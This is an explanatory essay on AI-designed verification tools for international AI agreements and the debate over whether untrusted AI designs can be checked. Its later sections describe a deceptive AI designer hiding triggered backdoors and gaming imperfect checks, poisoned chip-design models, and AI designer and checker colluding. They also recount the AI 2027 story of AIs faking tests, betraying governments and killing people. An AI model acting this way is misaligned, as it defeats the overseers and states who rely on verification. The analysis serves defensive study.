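# AI-designed verification technology for international AI agreements

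## What an AI agreement needs to verify, and where AI-designed tools come in

Verification means finding out whether a party keeps an agreement. States that agree to restrain their AI development would need it for the same reason that nuclear powers did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state may refuse to limit itself if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. Arms control shows that states can reach a deal without trusting each other. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how, for two decades, American inspectors outside a Russian missile factory X-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors watched an American site in Utah. AI would be harder to inspect than missiles, which are large and have one purpose,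 because an AI model is a computer file and the machines that produce it also do a lot of harmless work.

### What an agreement might limit

The file consists mostly of numbers called the model's weights. Training sets those numbers. The developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights a little after each batch, for weeks or months, on thousands of processors. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a question, and it leaves the weights unchanged. An agreement could limit either inference or training, which can create a more capable model.

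Proposals differ widely in what they would restrict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three verification goals: knowing where the relevant processors are, confirming that none of them is being used for a training run above an agreed size, and confirming that the test results reported for a model are authentic. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines more detailed rules that the United States and China might adopt. Developers would report every model during and after training, use no model, even internally, until it had passed agreed tests, and prevent models from being used for a list of forbidden purposes, such as covert influence campaigns. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further. It contains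 the full text of a treaty to delay AI that far exceeds human ability until developers can build it safely.

Whatever rule an agreement sets, Baker and colleagues divide verification into two parts. The first covers declared activity, which is what a state or company reports about its own computing. Inspectors have to check that the report is true and that the activity complies with the rule. The second covers undeclared activity. Inspectors have to account for all the computing in the data centres they know about, and satisfy themselves that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of processors. Baker and colleagues consider only activity that occupies thousands of processors for several months, which excludes university laboratories and small firms.

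Violations are easier to identify in chemical weapons inspections than in AI inspections. Sarin has no civilian use, as Uppsala University (2026) notes in a comparison of the two fields, so inspectors who find it have found a violation. A cluster of processors can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so finding one shows only that a violation could happen there.

The rules that inspectors can apply also track danger imperfectly. The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is the usual proxy for how dangerous it might be, but Scher and Thiergart call this proxy highly imperfect. They cite an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. A fixed limit on operations would therefore allow more capable models over time,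 and the danger could grow even if every party complied.

### Why the chips are the thing to watch

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but computing power comes from AI chips, which are physical processors specialised for training and running models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to build verification around these chips: advanced AI requires them, large quantities of them are detectable, a state can deny them to others, their capacity is measurable, and few companies make or own many of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones.

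Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to concentrate on chips rather than on data centres, the buildings that house them. Very large data centres are hard to hide, but developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. A state that wanted 100,000 chips for a forbidden run might place 5,000 in each of twenty buildings. Each building would draw about six megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to give it away. New chips, by contrast, come out of fewer than twenty factories, and inspectors could follow them from there. *Introducing Plan A*, an outline of a proposed agreement between two rival powers, reports an estimate that the parties could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the manufacturers' customer records.

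Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. Most chips that run models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* explains (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit where Scher and Cankaya also work). So if an agreement bans large training runs and a company says it uses its chips only to run models, inspectors need a way to test that claim. Chips in a large training run have to exchange far more data with one another than chips that only run models, and their pattern of power use may differ too. MIRI warns that such indirect signs are hard to rely on when a state is trying to disguise them. Stronger evidence has to come from the computation itself, which is what the owner of the chips least wants to reveal.

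### Two parties with opposite fears

The technical literature calls the inspected party the "prover" and the inspecting party the "verifier". Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that each state in a treaty between rivals would be both at once.

Cankaya makes worst-case assumptions about both parties. The inspected party may be a government working with all of its companies to break the rules secretly, and the inspecting party may be another such alliance that hopes to use the inspections to steal model weights, code and training data. Precautions against one of these dangers tend to worsen the other. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that every additional step to confirm compliance may expose strategically valuable information, and that efforts to limit the exposure leave doubt about compliance.

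A state that cheats on a treaty but still wants its benefits has to hide the cheating. Cankaya borrows the result from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile once the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Verification can therefore work by making discovery likely, even if some violations remain possible. Both sides must agree on what counts as discovery, however, because a faulty machine could also cause a mismatch in the records.

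### Three technical ideas

Much of the work on reconciling the two parties relies on the hash commitment. A hash function is a public algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the file produces a very different fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. An outsider could guess a very short message and test the guess, so careful schemes mix in a secret random number. An inspected party can give inspectors the fingerprints of its records today and keep the records to itself. If inspectors later ask for one record, they can detect any alteration by recomputing its fingerprint and comparing it with the one they were given.

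Commitments work well with spot checks. If a fraction p of the records conceals forbidden work, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 clean checks, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are illicit, whatever the size of the data centre. *If you can't trust then verify* emphasises this result. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the fingerprints cover everything the chips did and inspectors can recognise a violation in the records they check.

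The fingerprints could come from a simple network tap, a small box on a data-centre cable that reads the passing traffic and sends out a fingerprint of each block. The box's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the box to be secure: the circuit that reads the traffic, the circuit that computes the fingerprint and the link that carries it out. The AI servers at the other end of the cable are outside it, so the fingerprints would still match whatever crossed the cable even if the servers were full of malicious software. A small trusted computing base leaves fewer places for a flaw, so Cankaya's design gives the most sensitive jobs to very simple devices.

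A specification is the exact statement of what a design must do. For the box, it might read: "for each block of traffic received, send out the hash of that block and nothing else." Engineers can sometimes go beyond testing and write a formal proof that the design meets its specification, with a small program checking every step. Such a proof covers only what the specification mentions. The specification above doesn't mention timing, so a box could satisfy it and still signal stolen data through a pattern of delays, holding back some hashes by a thousandth of a second. Cankaya deals with this leak by having the inspected party's own equipment pass the hashes on in batches or at random moments, but a fix like this is possible only once someone has thought of the leak.

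### A plan and a checkable design

Little of this equipment is ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports much wider disagreement about verification hardware built into or attached to chips. The most optimistic experts expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. The shortage also worries people in the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

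If the obstacle is years of engineering, AI systems might do some of that work. Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* argues more generally for directing advanced AI labour towards safety research, risk assessment and the ability to restrain AI development when necessary. Verification tools belong mainly in the last category. But people may have reason to distrust the systems able to build them. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, would sabotage a verification system it was supposed to protect.

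How much this matters depends on what people ask the AI for. Suppose a system more capable than its overseers recommends a strategy for reducing AI danger, such as permitting one line of research, forbidding another, and handing certain decisions to machines by a certain date. The overseers can read every word and still not know whether the strategy would work, because that depends on predictions they cannot make themselves. They can only trust the system or ignore it. If the same system instead delivers the circuit for the fingerprinting box, with a one-page specification and a formal proof, engineers from rival states can each read the specification, check the proof with their own software and test the circuit. They can look for flaws this way without knowing whether the AI would have had a motive to introduce them.

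The second product is a checkable design, meaning a device, program or procedure whose correctness people can establish without trusting whoever made it. According to an article in Lawfare, all parties can examine software down to the last byte and prove it correct for its purpose, which they can't do with a human inspector's memory. Useful tools vary in how fully they can be checked. People can work through the mathematics of a rule for choosing which records to examine, but a procedure for guarding a building also depends on how the guards behave.

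An AI system could serve as a designer, a checker or an inspector in verification, and these roles require very different degrees of trust. As a designer, it produces the tool, and once people have checked the tool, its security no longer depends on the AI. As a checker, it searches a design for mistakes. People can confirm any mistake it finds, but if it reports finding none, they have to trust that report, so this role needs safeguards such as a proof that a simple program can recheck. As an inspector, the AI examines the evidence and decides whether a party has complied. Scher and Thiergart discuss a mutually trusted AI that would evaluate models without revealing their secrets, and Cankaya's system allows for "inspector agents". An AI inspector becomes a permanent part of the trusted computing base, and every verdict depends on its honesty. The proposal includes the designer's role and,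 with safeguards, the checker's, but not the inspector's.

Supporters of the proposal hold that AI systems can design verification tools that people can check, even if the systems are untrustworthy. Opponents reply that a capable, untrustworthy designer could hide flaws where the checkers do not look, so its designs should not be trusted either. Others would rather rely on tools simple enough for people to design themselves. The disagreement is about five questions: whether anyone can state the rules precisely enough to check a tool against them; whether people can confirm that an AI-made design is correct; whether they can show that a manufactured chip matches its design; whether attestation, in which a chip signs statements about itself with a secret key, withstands capable attackers; and whether better tools would make states more likely to reach an agreement.

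## The case that AI can design tools people can check

The argument for letting an untrusted AI design verification tools has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In most technical fields, checking a piece of work is much easier than producing it.
2. Verification tools are easier to check than most technical work, because each has a narrow function that people can test, attack and sometimes prove correct.
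3. States that distrust one another can each check the same design, with their own engineers and their own software.
4. So states can use an AI system's designs without trusting the system, provided they adopt only designs that pass.

The steps in this argument come from people who were mostly writing about other problems. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended the first step in 2022 as a claim about research in general. The engineer Eric Drexler and the inventors of a secure processor for AI chips supplied much of the rest.

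### Checking compared with inventing

Christiano was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, who had argued that people could not check the plans a very capable AI might offer for making AI safe. Christiano thought this overconfident, and when a reader asked, he gave examples of work that is easier to judge than to produce. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. A customer can judge software by using it, asking the programmer to explain it and having the programmer write good tests. Physicists can see that general relativity explains their observations far more easily than they could have invented it.

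Christiano's example closest to verification is the graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip. Anyone who can run experiments on a finished one can tell whether it is good, meaning that it computes quickly and correctly, and this is much easier than building it. He thought judging a chip's design and manufacturing process was almost certainly easier than creating them, too, though he had less experience there. Inspectors would also need to know that the chip does nothing else. Ordinary experiments could easily miss, for example, that it reveals a secret key when it receives a particular input.

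Other readers asked about designers who are trying to deceive. Christiano replied that someone who tries as hard as possible to make hardware that people will think is useful will typically make useful hardware. He said that making hardware that only seems useful is possible but harder, and that recognising a good argument that such hardware is faulty is easier than making the hardware. This suggests using a second AI to search the first one's design for flaws and explain any it finds. People would only have to follow the explanation, though they would still depend on the second AI to find the flaw.

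Critics in the same exchange objected that in many fields the hard part is knowing what to ask. A customer who can't program may see that a program works and never wonder whether anyone else could safely modify it. They also said that writing an exact specification is usually about as hard as writing the program, which was why nobody used formal proofs. This second objection is much weaker now. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude models prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and find bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The first objection still applies, because somebody has to decide which properties are worth proving.

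That complaint is less serious for a tool with a narrow function, such as the fingerprinting box for data-centre cables. Engineers can feed the box known traffic and compare the hashes, send it malformed traffic to see if it misbehaves, and prove that its circuit meets the specification. They might still overlook something, such as the leak through timing, but they have far fewer things to think of than if they were judging a plan for the future of AI.

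AI systems can also help check designs that people have made. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude on a new cryptographic tool that rested on thirty pages of original mathematical argument. Claude restated the main theorems in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Dalal took the result as strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions. He did not consider it a substitute for expert review, and an expert might well question the assumptions.

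### Showing a rival one fact and nothing else

States will want tools that reveal compliance and very little more. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) gave the name "structured transparency" to the goal of allowing useful uses of information without allowing misuse. The paper divides this goal into five parts. For example, when one side tests the other's secret AI model with secret questions, neither side should see the other's secrets, and nobody should be able to reconstruct them from the score. Both sides need evidence that the right model and questions were used, and evidence that the score came from running that model on those questions. Finally, neither side should be able to change these arrangements alone.

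Drexler applied the idea to security in *Security without Dystopia* (2024). Most of his building blocks limit how many questions an investigator may ask, about what, during which period, and with whose permission. Arms control already uses such limits. Rival powers have allowed surveillance flights over their military sites but restricted how often the aircraft could come and what cameras they could carry. Drexler adds that the more openly a monitoring system is designed, built and run, the more assurance it can give to parties that distrust each other. This supports the third premise, since rival states can each check a design only if they can see it.

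In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler argues that technical feasibility isn't the main obstacle to mutual security, because "advanced AI can do that heavy lifting". The tasks he gives AI include designing verification frameworks that protect legitimate secrets. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he expects provably secure software to be the first of the necessary abilities to arrive, because AI is improving quickly at coding and theorem proving. He expects structured transparency to follow, since it depends on trustworthy software, and large-scale manufacturing to come later still.

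The recent proofs about software libraries fit the first stage of this forecast. The later stages are predictions, and Drexler's essays do not describe any device in enough detail for an engineer to test it. He would also let AI systems search raw intelligence data for threats and report only what they find. That would make the AI an inspector, a role the four-step argument does not support.

### A processor that checks the chip's work

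Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a much more concrete proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops them from an idea of David Dalrymple's. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work. FlexHEGs are hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning functions built into or attached to AI chips that report on or restrict the chips' use. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read it, encrypt it and sign statements about it with a secret key. If sensors detected a break-in, a separate circuit would wipe the key.

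Suppose an agreement limits each training run to L arithmetic operations. Three chips contribute X, Y and Z operations to an intermediate result, and their guarantee processors sign a receipt for each amount. The processors pass the receipts on with the data and add them up, tracking the source of each contribution so that none is counted twice. The inspecting party learns only that the finished model took fewer than L operations. The owner can also show that no secret run took place by presenting receipts for permitted work that add up to the whole capacity of the data centre.

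The guarantee processor could also enforce the rules. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, favour this because penalties after a catastrophe would come too late. Their version would block a training run that exceeded the limit or had skipped a required safety test. States could change the rules through software updates, which might need signatures from an agreed number of governments. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working if its owner failed to install an update about every three months.

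Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider several ways to build such a device: new circuits, additions to existing chips, and a modified network card that would act as the guarantee processor. The design would be open source, so all parties could study it. A public design would not be enough by itself, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat the non-technical conditions for international trust as a separate problem. The device would also have to survive physical attack by a government, a harder test than secure processors usually face.

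Dalrymple's original, more ambitious version of the device would have had no software bugs and would have applied an agreed set of rules automatically. It would not have needed to report to anyone, so authorities would not even have had to know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip can count operations, but it can't determine from the computation whether an owner searching a program for security holes means to repair them or exploit them. Nor can engineers yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a chip to recognise one. Early devices would therefore need a register of owners and occasional physical inspections. This means the second premise of the argument about AI design fits a flexHEG that counts operations much better than one that assesses safety.

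Most of the flexHEG work proposes a tool for people to design. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, asks for a three-year research programme costing about $30 million and staffed by hardware and software experts. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse do not propose AI as the designer either. Petrie and colleagues propose AI design in one passage. Software-engineering AIs would write new ways of establishing claims about computations without exposing secrets, and other AIs would scrutinise them using at least as much computing power. Petrie and colleagues also hope that AI programming help will make the rules cheaper to update. Of these writers, only Drexler relies on AI design throughout.

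### An example: cheaper proofs of what a model computed

An AI designer might be asked to improve zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else. Suppose an agreement allows companies to run approved models but not to train new ones. A company gives inspectors a hash commitment to each approved model's weights, and network taps fingerprint everything that leaves the company's racks of chips. If the company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that this traffic is the ordinary output of an approved model, the racks can't be exchanging the updates that a large training run needs. The inspectors never see the weights or the users' conversations.

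These proofs are possible because random tests can take much less computation than the work they check. Running a model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C. A checker can choose a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. The two always match if the claim is true, and if the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, they match with probability at most 1/p when it is false. For the primes in some current systems, that probability is below one in two billion. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the usual way of multiplying takes a trillion multiplications, while the test takes about 300 million. A zero-knowledge proof combines such tests with cryptography that hides the numbers.

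Making the proof takes most of the computation. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token (the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step) for a model with 7 billion weights. Ammann and Dalrymple called such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

A July 2026 assessment of Plan A came to a more hopeful conclusion despite measuring a terrible overhead. On very small models, proving one token took over a million times as long as computing it. But inspectors could choose tokens at random afterwards and demand proofs of those alone. If a data centre reserves 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, it can prove

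0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = one token in every billion.

A cheater could then expect to pass off roughly a billion false tokens before being caught. At a few bytes each, they would carry a few gigabytes of hidden data. That is too little to be of much use for training, since one full update to a model with a trillion weights takes about a terabyte at one byte per weight.

In the discussion that followed, the assessor noticed that each step of the model produces "keys and values" as well as a token. These are stored numbers that the model uses when it writes later tokens, and for one recent model they come to an estimated 30 kilobytes per step. If they travel between racks, a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes, which is enough for thirty full updates, or many more if the cheat compresses them. The assessor still thought this tolerable, but it is a much weaker guarantee than the first figure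 suggested, because a cheat could use the allowance to send a few heavily compressed updates at a time.

In the other correction, a contributor to Plan A who had consulted specialists said that proving one token means proving the computation for every earlier token in the conversation. With 10,000 earlier tokens, the overhead rises from a million to ten billion, and the same budget proves one token in ten trillion. The assessment's author replied that the company could publish fingerprints of the stored keys and values, then prove a single step that starts from them, which would avoid repeating the earlier work. Inspectors would still catch a false value from an earlier step if they happened to choose that step. However, the proof would have to handle about 300 megabytes of stored values, so the saving would be smaller than it sounds.

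Much better systems appeared in November. Anthropic introduced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) and suggested that such proofs could help show compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives nearly the same range and explains that the comparison is with the time a fast commercial setup takes to read the same text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves. Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights, and the proof cost 6.4 cents.

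The old calculation gives a different result with these numbers. The table keeps the 0.1% budget and assumes that only text leaves the racks, at three bytes per token.

| Method | What one proof covers | What the budget can prove | False text before a cheat should expect to be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| July experiment | One token | 1 token in 1 billion | 3 gigabytes |
| July experiment, with 10,000 earlier tokens | One token | 1 token in 10 trillion | 30 terabytes |
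| FlashProve, default setting | One token after a 1,024-token passage | 1 token in about 90 million | 0.3 gigabytes |
| Solberg's Sable | A whole 4,096-token reply | 1 reply in about 50,000 | 0.6 gigabytes |

FlashProve's default setting still requires computation for a whole passage to check one token, so the specialists' correction applies to it. Sable avoids this problem by proving every token of a reply together, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, which rules out using Sable between rival states as it stands. The progress since July is also smaller than the table implies, because a self-described non-expert ran the July experiment on tiny models. Solberg's comparison with zkLLM, a 2024 system, is fairer, and it shows that Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast per weight and token.

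Another difficulty is that both systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while companies run their models with rounded decimals. The two versions sometimes choose different words. Solberg found that Sable's version of one model picked the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Song points out that an honest company running the original could therefore fail to produce a proof. Inspectors could accept small mismatches, but the July assessment estimated that a cheat could use them to hide about 0.3 bits of data in each token, perhaps a tenth of the information in the text itself. An agreement could instead require companies to run the whole-number version. Switching to it lowered the accuracy of two newer models by less than two percentage points on two standard tests.

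Other researchers have reduced the computation needed by proving less. Song's system checks random pieces of the original computation and allows for rounding. At its default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation on every reply and still pass. That may be enough to stop a company from secretly selling a cheaper model, but it would still let a treaty violator cheat substantially. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the main step for a model with 7 billion weights from 388 seconds to a few thousandths of a second. This speedup relies on the assumption that different models produce recognisably different internal values, and a government could put a lot of effort into breaking that assumption.

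The July assessment called reducing the computation that proofs need a good problem for autonomous AI research, because success can be measured with a number. An AI can try thousands of ideas and keep whichever makes the proofs faster. Rewarding speed alone would be dangerous, since leaving out a necessary test also makes a proof system faster, and people have already built faulty systems that accept false statements. The AI would therefore have to deliver a formal proof that its faster method rejects false statements. According to Solberg, FlashProve's protocol has such a proof in Lean, and the system handles a model with 400 billion weights, which shows that people can get such a proof for a system of realistic size. But Anthropic credits FlashProve to a team of people that includes university cryptographers, so it is not an example of an AI inventing such a system alone.

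The Lean proof covers FlashProve's protocol but not its programs, which have only been tested. The inspecting party relies on the program that checks proofs, and it can write its own checker from the published protocol. It doesn't need to trust the program that makes proofs, because even a malicious one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement past a correct checker. The inspected party does need to trust the program that makes proofs, which handles the secret weights and could leak them into the output if it has a flaw. That party would have to write the program itself or check the AI's version line by line.

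## The case that distrust of the designer extends to the design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose pessimism Christiano was answering, thinks people cannot safely use the most important work of an AI they distrust, however carefully they check it. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), on MIRI's website, makes this argument about "pivotal acts", meaning actions large enough to stop anyone from later destroying the world with AI. The argument assumes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at least as capable as people in most intellectual work. He writes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use once people have checked it.

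People can't perform such an act today, so he reasons that a plan that succeeds must rely on something about the world that the AI knows and they don't. Without that knowledge, they can't work out everything the plan would do. They could do so only if the AI were much weaker than people in that field.

Yudkowsky compares the checkers to people in the thirteenth century who receive the design of an air conditioner. Even with a correct drawing, they wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physics they haven't discovered. They could confirm that it works by building it and feeling the cold air. But they wouldn't know to ask whether the fluid in the pipes was poisonous, which is the question that matters when the designer is hostile.

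### How a deceptive designer uses the check

Engineers mostly check the work of people who want it to be right. Those people's mistakes fall more or less at random, so a test that tries many cases finds most of them. If a wiring mistake makes the fingerprinting box mishandle one block of traffic in a thousand, engineers who send a million random blocks through it are practically certain to notice.

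Now suppose the designer has made the box send out secret traffic in place of a hash whenever a block begins with one particular string of 128 bits. The chance that any of the million test blocks sets this off is about

10⁶ ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³³.

Tests meant to catch accidental mistakes don't check for flaws that hardly anyone would introduce by accident, so a deceptive designer would choose one of those flaws.

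The same thing can happen with any imperfect check. A few harmful designs will pass, and a deceptive designer will search for them, whereas an honest one is unlikely to produce one by accident. Suppose a set of checks misses only one flawed design in a thousand. A designer that can run the checks itself and try 3,000 flawed designs has a 95% chance of finding one that passes, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95 if the attempts are independent. Stricter checks would force it to try more designs, but an AI can do that with little effort.

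Supporters of AI design want rival states to check the same design openly, but a deceptive designer could practise on published checks. States could keep some tests secret until the AI had delivered its design. They would also have to limit how often it could try again, because every rejection reveals a little about the secret tests. A formal proof is a better defence against hidden triggers because it covers every possible block, but only for the properties in the specification.

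The AI can be a hostile designer even if it has no goals of its own. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) describes how outsiders can plant malicious examples in the public code from which chip-design models learn. A model trained on them may later write flawed circuits, and the flaws become permanent once a factory makes the chips. A state could try this on a model that its rival uses.

Carelessness is a problem too, especially when AI writes the tests. *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026) warns that AI-written tests for a chip can run properly and exercise most of the design, yet lack the input or the pass criterion needed to expose a security flaw. There may also be far more to check. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) predicts that checking will take relatively more effort as AI produces designs faster.

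### Whether checking is easier than designing

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, disputes the general claim that checking is easier than producing. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, where "verification" means checking a piece of work, he traces this belief to P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science. It says, roughly, that among problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles, some are hard to solve. Wentworth points out that the conjecture covers only problems already known to be easy to check.

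His counterexample is a program that eventually stops, which anyone can write. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

One reader replied that customers can refuse work that is hard to judge. Someone who wants a program that stops can ask for one that obviously stops and reject anything else. A defender of the essay answered that the problem is adversaries, who look for a case that will fool the checker. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence.

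The reader answered that nobody would write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI only requires a meaningful chance of catching fraud. He agreed that defenders have to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But he had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone explained them.

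The defender objected that if some flaws were too subtle for people to recognise, people wouldn't have noticed them, so the lack of examples proves little. The reader's answer is persuasive for software. If people can't follow an explanation of a security hole, the person who found it can show them by breaking into the system.

Another reader pointed out that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none remain, which matters more for treaties. A meaningful chance of catching each flaw may be enough for ordinary work, where people can repair the damage later. It is much less reassuring for a device that states install in every data centre, because one missed flaw would be in all of them.

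Customers have a considerable advantage, however, because they can demand evidence along with the product. Another example from the discussion is a number that is the product of exactly two primes. The maker can easily produce one by multiplying two large primes. Someone who sees only the result would have to factor it to check the claim, which is very hard. If the maker also hands over the two primes, the claim is easy to check.

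Some cryptographic tools depend on a large number whose prime factors nobody knows. If an AI supplies the number, it may have kept the factors, and studying the number won't reveal this. States could generate the number jointly, so that no single party learns the factors, or insist on a tool that doesn't need one. More generally, they can reject any part of a design that comes without evidence they can check. They would lose some good designs, but they would also remove many of the ways a deceptive designer could hide a flaw.

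In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says that if he thought checking was generally easy, he would consider delegation fundamentally workable and would agree with Christiano about most things. The proposal for AI-designed verification tools can work even if checking is generally hard, provided that some useful tools are easy to check and states refuse the rest.

### A theorem about trusted AI systems

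A mathematical result related to Turing's might seem to rule out trustworthy AI help altogether. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can have all three properties in their title, as they define them:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume it is safe.
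- A system is an AGI if, whenever a person can prove the answer to a question, the system has some chance of answering it too.

The 2026 version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". The new words are clearer because the theorem was never about whether an AI would harm anyone.

The simplest form of the proof uses a system A that checks whether programs stop. Someone writes a program G that runs A on G itself. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once. An accurate A can't answer that G stops, because G would then run forever, so it must give another answer, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this short proof that G stops, but A can't give that answer. The 2026 version extends the result to other properties of a program's behaviour,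 including whether it ever enters a state defined as harmful.

The theorem applies to a system that tries to answer every question of a certain kind, and its proof uses a question built from the system's own code. The theorem does not prevent people from checking one finished design. A circuit with 20 bits of memory that reads 8 bits at a time has 2²⁸ (about 270 million) combinations of memory and input, and a laptop can test every one against the specification. The fingerprinting box has far too many combinations to test this way, so engineers would need a formal proof, but the theorem does not rule one out.

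The theorem applies to an AI that checks designs. If the AI is accurate and people trust it, there will be some design it can't approve even though people can prove the design correct. This is a small loss, because people could approve that design themselves, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest that questions involving the system itself may become less far-fetched as AI becomes more general. An example would be a monitoring device that consulted the AI that had checked it. But the theorem adds little to Yudkowsky's case, because it assumes a system that never makes a false claim, and he is worried about one that lies.

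### When the checkers are also AIs

Supporters of AI design would have a second AI check the first one's work for flaws. Yudkowsky expects this to fail once both systems are much more capable than people, because the designer can bribe the checker. The designer could hide instructions in its design for building a new AI that would divide the gains between the two systems. The checker would recognise the offer and approve the design, while people would see nothing unusual.

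*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025, shows how such collusion could corrupt a treaty. In the "race" ending, one of the story's two, the United States and China have each built an AI with goals its makers did not intend. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal under which both countries will replace them with a new system, Consensus-1, that is supposed to care about everyone. The old AIs design Consensus-1 and the chips it runs on, and both countries carry out the replacement while international monitors watch. But the deal is really a compromise between the two AIs, and Consensus-1 serves their goals. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

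In this story, verification works in the narrow sense that both states do what they agreed to do, but disaster follows because nobody can tell what the states have agreed to install.

Consensus-1 also appears in the "slowdown" ending, where the American AI is loyal to its makers but the Chinese AI is not. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats warn China about its AI and offer a series of tests. China has its own older models build and run the tests, and its AI passes, possibly because it has been in charge of security in the data centres where the tests run. The two AIs then negotiate a secret treaty and a decoy treaty for the public. The same system enforces both, using chips that run only treaty-compliant AIs. The decoy prevents a war, but the Chinese AI has betrayed its government, which later falls in a coup.

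The story shows a weak point in the idea that each state can check designs with its own engineers and software, though a story is not evidence that any of this will happen. A state whose software comes from a dishonest AI has no independent check. Consensus-1 is a poor match for the proposal because it enforces the treaty and people have to trust it permanently. In a more relevant episode earlier in the race ending, the American AI builds a tool for reading AI systems' thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that the AI's own thoughts are harmless. A false hash from the fingerprinting box would be much easier to expose, because people can recompute any hash but can't look up an AI's true thoughts to compare.

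### Too weak to matter or too strong to check

Yudkowsky's claim implies that any verification tool powerful enough to make the world safe by itself would be too complicated for people to fully check.

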